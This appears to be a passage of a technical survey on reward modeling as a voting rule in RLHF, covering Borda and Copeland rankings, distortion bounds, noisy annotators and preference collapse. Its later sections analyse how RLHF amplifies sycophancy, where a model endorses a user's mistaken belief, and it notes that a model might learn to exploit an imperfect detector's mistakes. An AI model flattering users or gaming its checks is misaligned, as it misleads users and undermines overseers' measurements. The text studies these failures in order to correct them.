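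Majority labels make the infinite-reward problem unavoidable in such cases. Response a never loses a labeled comparison, so its reward is finite only with an L2 penalty, and the size of the rewards then depends heavily on that penalty:

| Penalty λ | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| 0.01 | 1.82 | 0 | −1.82 |
| 0.001 | 3.47 | 0 | −3.47 |

The gap between a and b equals the gap between b and c, although 60% of annotators agree on the first pair and 90% agree on the second. The majority vote removes the size of each majority from the data.

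Copeland also depends on having enough annotators to identify the true majority. Suppose the developers label each pair many times, asking a new randomly chosen panel each time, and record the panel's majority vote:

| Panel size | Label favors a over b (or a over c) | Label favors b over c | Average win rate of a | Average win rate of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
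| 3 | 64.8% | 97.2% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 99.1% | 68.3% | 65.4% |

With panels of three, b still ranks first, but with panels of five, a does. Larger panels push the win rates closer to 0 or 1, so the rule moves gradually from Borda to Copeland, and a developer who takes majority votes of three people gets a rule between the two.

Once the labels show the true majorities, the majority winner a ranks first whatever the distribution D of responses, as long as both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from D. With individual votes, a loses its lead when c makes up more than a quarter of the draws. Only majority winners have this guarantee. In a cycle, the ranking still depends on D because each response's number of wins depends on which rivals appear most often.

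Majority labels have drawbacks too. If the disagreements were errors around a shared score, majority labels discard useful evidence about the size of each reward gap. A shift in opinion from 49% to 51% can also reverse a label, but it changes a Borda average only slightly. Shared parameters remain a problem. Xiao and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues had studied this loss for linear rewards and found that it satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not the other requirements.

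### Changing the loss instead

Developers could instead keep every vote and change the loss. An and colleagues propose two losses for this purpose, Soft Kemeny and Soft Copeland.

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise votes. In the worked example, the 100 annotators express 300 pairwise preferences. The ranking a, b, c contradicts 40 + 40 + 10 = 90 of them, and b, a, c contradicts 110, so the Kemeny rule puts a first. The rule always puts a majority winner first when one exists, because moving that response to the top of any ranking that places it lower reduces the number of contradictions.

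Counting contradictions gives a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, which gradient descent can't use. Soft Kemeny replaces the jump with a smooth curve. Let d be the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. The loss for that vote is

σ(−d/τ),

where τ is a positive number that sets how gradual the curve is. As τ approaches zero, a vote adds nearly 1 to the loss if the rewards contradict it and nearly 0 if they agree. An and colleagues prove that the minimizing rewards then approach a Kemeny ranking, or the best one the reward model can represent.

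Under Soft Kemeny, any one vote can add at most 1 to the loss, whereas a vote against the fitted ranking adds more and more to the Bradley–Terry loss as the reward gap widens.

This cap makes training harder. The slope of the loss is proportional to σ(d/τ) · (1 − σ(d/τ)), which is small whenever the gap is large in either direction. An and colleagues point out the benefit that training stops widening gaps that are already correct. But at d = −5τ, where the pair is in the wrong order, the slope is less than 3% of its value at d = 0, so gradient descent may leave a badly misordered pair where it is. The Bradley–Terry loss is steepest for those pairs.

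Soft Copeland uses

−tanh(κ · (σ(d/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2) · d²,

where κ controls how quickly the curve levels off. (The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1.) An and colleagues include the penalty because otherwise the average loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap widens in the majority's favor. The same is true of Soft Kemeny, for which they include no penalty, so with free scores it generally has no finite minimum either when the majorities form a consistent ranking.

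The name Soft Copeland is questionable. When the loss averages over many people's votes, each pair's tanh term is multiplied by the margin on that pair, so a 90–10 contest counts four times as much as a 60–40 contest. The Copeland rule counts them equally. As the tanh curve sharpens and the penalty shrinks, minimizing the loss plus the penalty amounts to minimizing the number of contradicted votes, which is the Kemeny rule again. An and colleagues prove a limit involving Copeland scores, but those scores count how many other responses a response beats under the learned reward, not how many majority contests it wins among annotators.

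The distinction between Copeland and a sharpened Soft Copeland loss matters only when there is a cycle or a tie. When a majority winner exists, both put it first. In the 40–35–25 example, each response wins one majority contest, so Copeland gives a three-way tie, while the sharpened Soft Copeland loss favors the ranking a, b, c.

An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, giving each alternative its own score. In one experiment, they simulated hidden context by drawing each comparison from one of several utility functions. The Bradley–Terry loss often did not rank the majority winner first. Soft Copeland usually did when the majority was stable, and Soft Kemeny always did.

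They report that the Bradley–Terry ranking stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences came from a consistent set of utilities. If they converted utilities into win probabilities with the usual logistic curve, the Bradley–Terry model would be exactly right and the two rankings should match, apart from sampling error. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from sampling or optimization rather than the voting rule.

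These preferences are synthetic, and Xiao and colleagues describe their study as primarily theoretical, so neither paper shows how often Borda and majority winners differ in real preference data. Measuring that would take many votes on each of nearly all the pairs among several responses to the same prompt. With 100 randomly chosen annotators per pair, the standard error of an estimated win probability near one half is about 5 percentage points, which is barely small enough to distinguish a 60% majority from an even split.

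### Rules that need only win probabilities

Borda, Copeland and Kemeny can all be computed from the same table of win probabilities. Voting theorists call such rules C2, after Peter Fishburn's 1977 classification. They matter here because pooled, anonymous comparisons provide only these probabilities.

Many familiar voting rules can't be computed from win probabilities. Positional scoring rules, such as Borda and plurality, give each response a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Borda is the only one of these rules that can be computed from win probabilities.

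An example with two annotators shows why. If one ranks the responses a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if the rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b. A rule that uses only win probabilities must therefore give the same result in both cases. But the middle response on both ballots is b in the first case and a in the second. If second place scores more than the average of first and third, b beats a in the first case and a beats b in the second. If it scores less, these results are reversed. The results match only if second place scores exactly the average.

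With more than three responses, the same argument applies to any three neighboring places on the ballot, so the points must fall by equal steps from top to bottom, which is the Borda count up to a change of scale. This also explains why annotators had to see all three responses together to produce the earlier plurality result from best-of-three choices.

Rules that don't assign points by position leave more choice. Maximin ranks each response by its worst win probability, so a response does well if no rival beats it badly. Maximal lotteries choose a probability for each response instead of a single winner. They choose the probabilities so that a response drawn from the lottery is at least as likely as not to be preferred to a response drawn in any other way. The following table applies the rules to both examples from this section:

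| Rule | Worked example (60–30–10) | Cycle (40–35–25) |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | b first | b first |
| Copeland | a first | three-way tie |
| Kemeny | a first | a first |
| Maximin | a first | a first |
| Maximal lottery | a every time | a 50%, b 20%, c 30% |

In a cycle of three responses, the maximal lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Response a gets the highest probability because b's win over c has the largest margin. When there is a majority winner, the lottery always chooses it.

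Halpern and colleagues trace maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras and to later work by Fishburn. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability of that response, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are. Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea of maximal lotteries to a language model. It trains the model against other versions of itself to look for a policy whose responses aren't beaten on average by those of any other policy. Developers who use it don't have to rank the responses in a single order, so they don't have to break cycles.

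A Bradley–Terry reward model keeps only the average win rates. Once developers have fitted one and thrown away the comparisons, they can't recover what Copeland, maximin or a maximal lottery would have chosen.

### Compromise or blandness

Whether b's win in the worked example is a failure depends on what one wants from a collective choice. Sixty annotators rank a first, but the other forty rank it last, while nobody ranks b last.

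Halpern and colleagues argue for Borda on the grounds that it rewards broad acceptability over a narrower group's strong support, and so tends to choose compromises over polarizing responses. They cite Eric Maskin's 2025 article on Borda's rule for this view. On this view, the problem with majority rule is that a 51% majority can impose its first choice on everyone else, even if almost everyone would have been content with another response.

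The opposing argument is that Borda favors bland candidates. Halpern and colleagues attribute it to Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's book *Majority Judgment* (2010). Suppose that, among five responses, 70% of annotators rank a distinctive response x first and a safe response y second. The other 30% rank x last and y second, and they divide their first choices equally among the remaining three responses. Response x wins 70% of its comparisons. Response y loses to x 70–30 but beats each of the others 90–10, so its average win rate is 75%. The Borda count puts y first, although 70% of annotators prefer x and nobody considers y the best.

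Halpern and colleagues present this as a criticism of the voting rule. They offer no measurements linking it to the cautious, generic answers that people complain about in chatbots.

The compromise argument is also somewhat overstated, because Borda gives the minority no veto. With three equally sampled responses, one that 90% of annotators rank first wins under both Borda and majority rule, even if the other 10% find it intolerable. Rankings also don't measure how strongly annotators feel. The forty annotators who ranked response a last may detest it or may consider all three responses nearly equal, and the win probabilities are the same either way. Average utility would differ between these cases, but comparisons don't record it.

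The strongest reason to hesitate over Borda in reward modeling is probably that the result depends on the comparison distribution. Election candidates choose to stand and voters can examine them, but in reward modeling the rivals are whatever responses the developers happened to sample. Response b's lead over a depends on how often the developers sampled c, so a developer who defends b as a fair compromise has to explain why people's opinions of c should carry that much weight.

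## When the response with the highest average utility loses

Suppose the three responses in the worked example are worth these amounts to the annotators:

| Number of annotators | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Every annotator ranks the responses as before, so the win probabilities and fitted rewards don't change. Response b gets the highest reward even though a has more than twice its average utility.

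In the college admissions example, the majority causes the result because well-off students outnumber those who need the Pell Grant. But in the worked example, the majority favors the response with the higher average utility in all three pairs, and the reward model still ranks a and b in the wrong order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist.

### Percentiles instead of utilities

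For any one person, a response has a percentile, which is the share of the comparison distribution that the person ranks below it, with ties counting one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score is the average of these percentiles. Writing uᵢ(y) for the value of y to person i, and Fᵢ for the function that turns that person's utilities into percentiles, we have

Borda score of y = average over people of Fᵢ(uᵢ(y))

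average utility of y = average over people of uᵢ(y).

The identity comes from changing the order of two averages. A Borda score averages over people and over rivals, and averaging over the rivals first, separately for each person, gives that person's percentile. (Siththaranjan and colleagues count ties in full when they define Fᵢ. If nobody is indifferent between two different responses, this adds the same constant to every score under uniform sampling.)

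With three equally sampled responses, an annotator's favorite has a percentile of 0.83, the middle one 0.50 and the last 0.17. When the response changes from a to b, the 60 annotators each lose 7 units of utility but only 0.33 in percentile. The 30 each gain only 3 units of utility but 0.67 in percentile, because b is their favorite and a is their last choice. The remaining 10 each gain 1 unit of utility and 0.33 in percentile. Across all 100 annotators, the change lowers total utility by 320 units and raises total percentile by 3.3.

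The shape of Fᵢ determines how much the two standards differ. If every person's utilities were spread evenly over the same interval, Fᵢ would be the same straight line for everyone, and Borda would rank responses exactly by average utility. If utilities follow a bell curve, with most responses in the middle and a few at the extremes, Fᵢ is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends, so a superb response gets only a slightly higher percentile than a good one. In the worked example, response a could be worth 1,000 to the 60 annotators and its percentile would still be 0.83.

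This compression has some merit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Percentiles also give everyone the same total influence, since each person's percentiles average one half, whereas someone whose utilities run into the thousands can dominate average utility. The percentile is an odd measure of what matters to a person, though, because it depends on the comparison distribution. If developers added responses that the 60 annotators rank between b and a, those annotators' preference for a over b would count for more.

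### When Borda and average utility agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility. A person's deviation for a response is the amount by which they value it above or below its average utility. These deviations must have the same distribution for every response and be independent across responses. A further technical condition rules out distributions in which a small advantage in average utility would not affect the vote.

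The proof is short. A random person prefers y to z when the advantage of y in average utility is larger than the deviation for z minus the deviation for y. Let G(t) be the probability that this difference between deviations is less than t. Since the deviations have the same distribution for every response and are independent, G is the same function for every pair, and

P(y, z) = G(average utility of y − average utility of z).

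This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model with G in place of σ. A response with higher average utility than another does at least as well against every rival and better in at least one comparison, so it has the higher Borda score.

Annotators' random mistakes can reasonably be treated as independent and equally spread across responses, but differences in taste fit these conditions less well. People who like one long answer tend to like others, so their deviations are not independent, and people's values vary more for a divisive response than for a bland one. The worked example violates both conditions. The spreads are unequal because the deviations for a are +4 and −6, while those for c are all zero. The deviations are not independent because the ten people who value b below its average also value a below its average.

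### Why comparisons cannot identify average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that deterministically turns comparisons into a reward, not just Bradley–Terry, gets the order of average utilities wrong for some population, even with unlimited data.

Two responses are enough to show why. Suppose that 60% of people prefer y and 40% prefer y′, and consider two populations:

| Population | Value to the 60% (y, y′) | Value to the 40% (y, y′) | Average of y | Average of y′ |
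|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Both populations produce the same comparisons, 60 to 40 in favor of y, so any method must return the same rewards for both. Ranking y first is wrong for the second population, ranking y′ first is wrong for the first, and a tie is wrong for both.

The worked example has the same ambiguity. The rankings stay the same as long as the 60 annotators who like response a best value it at more than 3, but its average utility exceeds that of response b only if they value it at more than about 4.67. The same comparisons could therefore come from a population for which b's victory is the right result or from one for which it is wrong.

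The proof also applies to Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries. When people always choose the response they prefer, identifying the annotators doesn't help either, because even a person's complete ranking doesn't show how much they prefer one response to another.

Nobody can observe average utility, but Shirali and colleagues defend it as a standard when each annotator's answers follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Such answers determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to one person's rewards shifts the averages of all the responses equally and so keeps their order, but it can change which response is best for the worst-off person. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem, and they take equal weights as the natural choice. Their argument requires that annotators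 sometimes choose the response they like less.

### Annotators who answer with noise

Suppose that person i chooses y over y′ with probability

σ(η · (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))),

where η is the annotators' precision. Unlike in the reward model, everyone has their own utilities. As η grows, people approach the perfectly consistent annotators of the previous examples.

Noise carries information about how much people care. Someone who barely prefers y will choose y′ nearly half the time, and someone with a great deal at stake almost never will. For small differences the logistic curve is close to a straight line, σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4, and averaging over the population gives

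P(y, z) ≈ ½ + (η/4) · (average utility of y − average utility of z).

Averaging again over the rivals z gives y a Borda score of about ½ plus η/4 times the amount by which its average utility exceeds that of a typical rival. In this case, Borda ranks responses by average utility.

But the line is close to the curve only when t is small. At t = 1 it gives 75%, close to the true 73%. At t = 2 it gives 100%, while the curve is only at 88%. Beyond that the curve flattens out, so a preference ten times as strong has less than ten times the effect on the vote.

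Consider a new response that leaves 80% of people worse off by 1 and the other 20% better off by 10, compared with the current one. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. With η = 1, the share of answers that favor the new response is

0.8 × σ(−1) + 0.2 × σ(10) = 0.8 × 0.269 + 0.2 × 1.000 = 41.5%.

The fitted reward of the new response is therefore 0.34 lower than that of the current one. If the minority gained 100 instead of 10, the average gain would be 19.2, but the new response would still be chosen 41.5% of the time. The minority already chooses it almost every time, so a larger benefit would hardly change their answers.

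The same population gives a different result when its answers are noisier:

| Precision η | Share favoring the new response | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 41.5% | 80.0% |
| No noise | 20.0% | – |

The new response wins the vote when η is below about 0.5 and loses when η is above that. Developers who care about average utility can therefore do better with erratic annotators than with careful ones. However, they need more data, because distinguishing a 50.3% share from an even split takes more than 100,000 answers.

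Noise can also correct the order in the worked example. With the utilities given above and all pairs compared equally often, the average win rates against rivals are:

| Precision η | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 47.2% | 44.3% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 52.2% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 61.0% | 59.6% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 62.9% | 26.8% |
| No noise | 60.0% | 65.0% | 25.0% |

Response b overtakes a when precision reaches about 2.25. Its advantage came from beating c nine times in ten, but 90 annotators value it only 1 unit more than c. At η = 1, each of them chooses c over b 27% of the time, which removes most of that advantage. The 60 annotators who favor a prefer it to both rivals too strongly for the noise to affect their choices.

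Shirali and colleagues found the same effect in their example with two types of people, where y₂ has the highest average reward. Under uniform sampling, DPO favors y₁ over y₂ when η is 1 but favors y₂ when η is ½. In another of their examples, three equally common types of people judge summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but at η = 1 the medium summary beats each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7% because strong preferences count for little more than mild ones.

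In a calculation based on the Pew survey on electric vehicles, the answer "not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the Borda count ranked a different answer first.

All this assumes that η is the same for everyone. If some people answer more consistently than others because of care or temperament, their preferences look stronger than they are. Even in the nearly linear range, Borda would then approximate an average weighted toward consistent annotators, and anonymous comparisons would not reveal the weighting.

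### How bad the worst case is

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved their bounds on distortion, the worst-case ratio of attainable to delivered average utility, for people who answer with Bradley–Terry noise. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so η describes how reliably someone chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0. (They write β for this quantity.)

Their bounds depend on how far the logistic curve is from a straight line over that range. Per unit of utility, a tiny difference moves a person's vote more than the largest possible difference does, by the factor

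R = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

For very noisy annotators R is close to 1, and for precise ones it is about η/2.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each annotator makes a single comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below R when there are many responses. In their construction, a small minority values one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and each of the others at a tiny positive amount. If η = 10 and that amount is 0.01, a minority of 4.8% makes every pair split evenly. The special response then has an average utility of 0.048 and the others 0.0095, a ratio of about 5. Because every win probability is one half, a rule can find the special response only by guessing.

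The paper proves that the Borda winner's distortion is at most R². The Borda winner wins at least half its comparisons, so its average utility is at least 1/R of that of a typical compared response. The response with the highest average utility can't be too far above that typical response, or it would have won more comparisons than the Borda winner. Each of these two steps can lose a factor of R, so the bound grows like η²/4, while the worst example in the paper has a distortion of about η for large η.

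Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of that gap with an upper bound of 2R, or about η. Their result assumes that the rivals all have equal weight, whereas the R² bound holds for any comparison distribution. It is also weaker than R² when η is below about 3.8. The following table expresses precision as the chance that an annotator chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0:

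| Chance of choosing the better response | η | Floor for any rule (R) | Borda, any distribution (R²) | Borda, equal weights (2R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 9.2 |

Maximal lotteries match the lower bound exactly, but Copeland doesn't. Alipour and Goyal prove the same 2R upper bound for Copeland as for Borda, along with a worst case of about η. So a developer who switches to majority labels gets the majority winner but no better guarantee about average utility.

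Without noise, the distortion of Borda and Copeland has no finite bound. If 51% of people value y at 0.001 more than y′, and 49% value y′ at 1 more than y, both rules choose y. Plurality's distortion without noise is bounded if each person's utilities add up to 1, which Alipour and Goyal consider counterintuitive because plurality is so vulnerable to spoilers. They find the opposite with noise, where plurality's distortion can grow exponentially with η or in proportion to the number of responses, whichever is smaller.

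These guarantees are set by the worst-case population, so they give little information about a typical one. The value of η is also uncertain for real annotators, because noise and conflicting tastes are indistinguishable in pooled data.

### When the comparisons match the model

Those bounds apply to methods that can choose any response. The exponential distortion that Gölz and colleagues found for RLHF arises when training must also keep the model near the reference policy. A version of their example with η = 10 shows the conditions needed for this distortion.

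Suppose one person in 5,000 values response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because its few supporters choose it every time. If c makes up more than 99.99% of the compared responses, b gets a higher reward than a. Suppose also that the reference policy produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. A model that must stay close to the reference policy can't move to c, so it moves to b, although a has about 500 times b's average utility.

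Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the damage comes from a mismatch between the distribution of compared responses and the reference policy, not from RLHF itself. They analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. In what they call a representative regime, distortion is proportional to η · B, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. When the distributions match, distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant.

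B grows slowly because it is a logarithm. If no response is more than 1,000 times as likely under one distribution as under the other, B is about 7. A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and Haghtalab is an author of both. Gölz and colleagues explicitly left the matched case open. The reply also keeps their main assumptions, including bounded utilities and Bradley–Terry noise in each person's answers. The word "decent" in its subtitle is about right for its guarantee, which weakens as annotators become more precise and does not limit the loss when people always choose the response they prefer.

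How closely the distributions match depends on how developers collect their data. The match is close if they sample both responses from the model they are about to train, but it may not be if they reuse a public dataset of other models' responses.

### What richer feedback recovers

The most direct remedy is to ask people to rate how much they value each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that least-squares regression on these ratings recovers average utility, because the mean is the number that minimizes the total squared distance to a set of ratings. In the worked example, it would return 6, 2.8 and 2. But the ratings must be accurate and on a common scale, and two people who value a response equally may rate it 7 and 9.

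Developers can learn more from comparisons if they track which ones came from the same person. If they ask each person the same question twice and the noise is independent, about half of the indifferent people will change their answer, but almost nobody with a firm preference will.

The example behind the floor R also stops working if each annotator compares one response with two others. The special response then wins both comparisons 26.2% of the time, because its few supporters choose it twice, compared with 25% for every other response. Gölz and colleagues therefore claim the floor for all rules only when each annotator makes one comparison. When annotators make more, they prove it only for rules that give little weight to a response that loses every majority contest.

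Halpern and colleagues describe two 2026 papers, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues, that develop this approach for utilities that are linear in known features. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences in the population. Developers could then maximize average utility or choose a different objective. For example, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average utility as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first.

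Asking about three responses at once is another way to link answers. Chidambaram and colleagues argue in their title for the "necessity of ternary preferences." Halpern and colleagues also cite work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues in which picking the best of three responses identifies preferences almost completely, again under structural conditions. Developers who collect rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, already have such data and lose the link only when they split the rankings into anonymous pairs.

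Multiple answers from the same person are harder to use when developers skip the reward model, as in DPO. Shirali and colleagues designed a first-order correction to DPO for data that pairs each comparison with another by the same person, but it is only approximate. If every type of user judges every pair, they can construct a loss that leads to the policy with the best average reward. However, that loss uses only the pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that no loss of this direct kind can do better. Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes considerable resources.

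The time annotators take to choose could help show how strong their preferences are, without any additional questions. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Echenique and colleagues on these response times. A quick choice suggests a clearer preference than a slow one, but developers would have to separate hesitation from the time it takes to read a long response.

Identifying preferences in theory is also easier than estimating them from a realistic amount of data. In the example where a minority gains 10, its members choose the worse response once in about 22,000 comparisons. Developers would have to observe those rare mistakes to tell a gain of 10 from a gain of 100. Including responses of intermediate value would work better. Suppose a person compares neighbors in a series of responses worth 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 to them. They choose the worse response 12% of the time at each step, which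 is often enough to measure each gap, and the five gaps add up to 10.

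## From the reward ranking to the model's behavior

Users see responses from a language model that developers have trained to earn high rewards, not the rewards themselves. How often the trained model gives each response depends on the rewards and on how often it gave that response before training.

### The best policy for a given reward

The training objective is the average reward of the model's responses minus (1/β) times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the developers could set the probability π(y) of every response freely, and write π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference policy. Moving a little probability from y′ to y improves the objective whenever

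r(y) − (1/β) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

is larger for y than for y′. At the best policy no such move helps, so this quantity is the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(β · r) over the reference policy's responses.

The ratio of new to old probability is therefore exp(β · r(y)) / Z, which rises with the reward. Because the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score, this ratio does too, as Halpern and colleagues point out. The Borda count thus determines which responses gain the most relative to their original probability, but not which are most probable afterwards.

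The fitted rewards in the worked example are about 0 for b, −0.15 for a and −1.17 for c. If the reference policy gives a 90% of the time, b 1% and c 9%, training with β = 1 multiplies b's probability by 1.23 and a's by only 1.06, but b still makes up 1.2% of the trained model's responses. With β = 10, it makes up 4.6%. Response b becomes more likely than a only when β exceeds about 31, and a response that the reference policy never gives can't appear at any β.

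A uniform reference removes this effect and leaves only the rewards:

| Optimization strength β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| 3 | 39% | 60% | 2% |
| 10 | 19% | 81% | under 0.01% |

At β = 10, the gap of 0.15 between a and b makes the trained model answer b more than four times as often as a. Yet 60% of the annotators prefer a to b, so a model that always answered a would be preferred to the trained model in 58% of comparisons.

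As β grows, response a's share rises and then falls. A response's share rises while its reward is above the trained model's average reward, which also rises with β. The average passes a's reward at a β of about 1.7, where a's share peaks at 41%.

The size of the reward gaps now matters as well as their order. The L2 penalty of λ = 0.1 from the earlier example shrinks the gap between *b* and *a* to about 0.06. At β = 10, the trained model gives *b* about 65% of the time and *a* about 35%.

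### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with a case where 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses. If training maximizes reward with no KL term, the model always gives that response. With a KL term and a uniform reference, the model gives it 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 100.

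At β = 1 the model's shares match the vote, which Xiao, Li and colleagues call preference matching. But the match depends on the uniform reference, and no real language model is uniform over its possible responses. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer y to y′, while the reference policy gives y only one ninth as often as y′. At β = 1 the trained model gives y 14% of the time, even though the reward model matches the vote exactly. When the reference puts nearly all its probability on one response, the trained model does too. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse, and show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias toward the reference.

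They looked for the effect in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses and compared how probable each was under the reference policy. One response was very often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's predicted votes were much less lopsided. They suggest length may be responsible, because a model multiplies one probability per word fragment, so longer texts tend to have much lower probabilities.

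That measurement covers only exact strings of text, so it is limited evidence about the model's behavior. A model can express the same advice in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability. A particular wording of one kind of advice can be a million times less likely than a particular wording of another, even if the model gives both kinds equally often. Users notice how often the model gives each kind of advice, which depends on the total probability of all its wordings. The experiment didn't measure that total.

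Their remedy replaces the KL term with a reward for varied output (the entropy of the policy), which makes the best policy proportional to exp(r) regardless of the reference policy. Without restrictions, this method made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, so they limited it to responses to which the reference policy already assigns reasonably high probability. In their main comparison, the mismatch (measured as a KL divergence) between the model's relative probabilities and the reward model's predictions fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

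When people disagree, however, matching the reward model is different from matching their preferences. In the worked example, preference matching would produce a 40% of the time, b 46% and c 14%, whereas the annotators' first choices split 60%, 30% and 10%. The method reproduces the Bradley–Terry fit, including its placement of b above a.

### How training amplifies a trait

Responses often share traits, such as length, caution or flattery, and a developer may care more about how common a trait becomes than about any single response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change from the policy formula. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that have the trait. Let M₁ be the average of exp(β · r) over those responses and M₀ the average over the rest. Training changes the trait's share by

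p · (1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z.

The trait spreads exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. When β is small, this means that responses with the trait have the higher average reward. When β is large, the few highest-scoring responses dominate M₁ and M₀, so the result can differ from a comparison of average rewards. The factor p · (1 − p) is small if the reference policy almost always or almost never shows the trait, so a model that already sticks to the facts consistently has less room to change.

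Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. In the worked example, suppose the user has made a mistake that responses b and c endorse and a corrects. Under a uniform reference, two thirds of the responses are sycophantic. Training at β = 1 lowers this to 60%, because c is so unpopular that b and c have a lower average reward than a. Training at β = 10 raises it to 81%, because b has the highest reward. Training switches from reducing sycophancy to increasing it at a β of about 4.7.

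In this population, 60% of annotators prefer the correction to either sycophantic response. Strong optimization still makes the model more sycophantic, because b gets its high Borda score largely from beating c, the other sycophantic response.

Shapira and colleagues relate the reward to annotator bias, which they measure as the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the sign of this bias determines whether agreeing or correcting responses have the higher average reward. If they don't, this conclusion follows only when the bias is large relative to the model's errors. The worked example is consistent with this result, which concerns average rewards and weak optimization, but it shows that the result guarantees little when β is large.

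To see how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

They then applied best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A model fully trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the model it started from. These results support the account of optimization, but they don't test the Borda theorem, since nobody compared the rewards with win rates from a known population.

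Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. With a uniform reference and N = 4, the worked example gives b 80% of the time, a 19% and c 1%, close to the shares from training at β = 10. Those shares would be the same whether b led a by 0.0001 or by 100. A developer who selects responses this way applies the Borda ranking directly, and penalties that shrink the gaps between rewards make no difference.

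Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction, measured by KL divergence from the ordinary trained model, that keeps a trait from becoming more common. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every response with the trait. In the worked example at β = 10, subtracting about 0.08 from the rewards of b and c keeps sycophancy at two thirds. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training against an imperfect one may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

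### DPO and IPO

Direct preference optimization skips the reward model by running the policy formula backwards. Rearranged, the formula reads

r(y) = (1/β) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant.

Every policy that gives every response a nonzero probability is therefore the best policy for some reward. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly. The constant cancels because the loss depends only on differences between rewards. If the policy can assign any probabilities, minimizing the loss over policies is equivalent to minimizing it over rewards.

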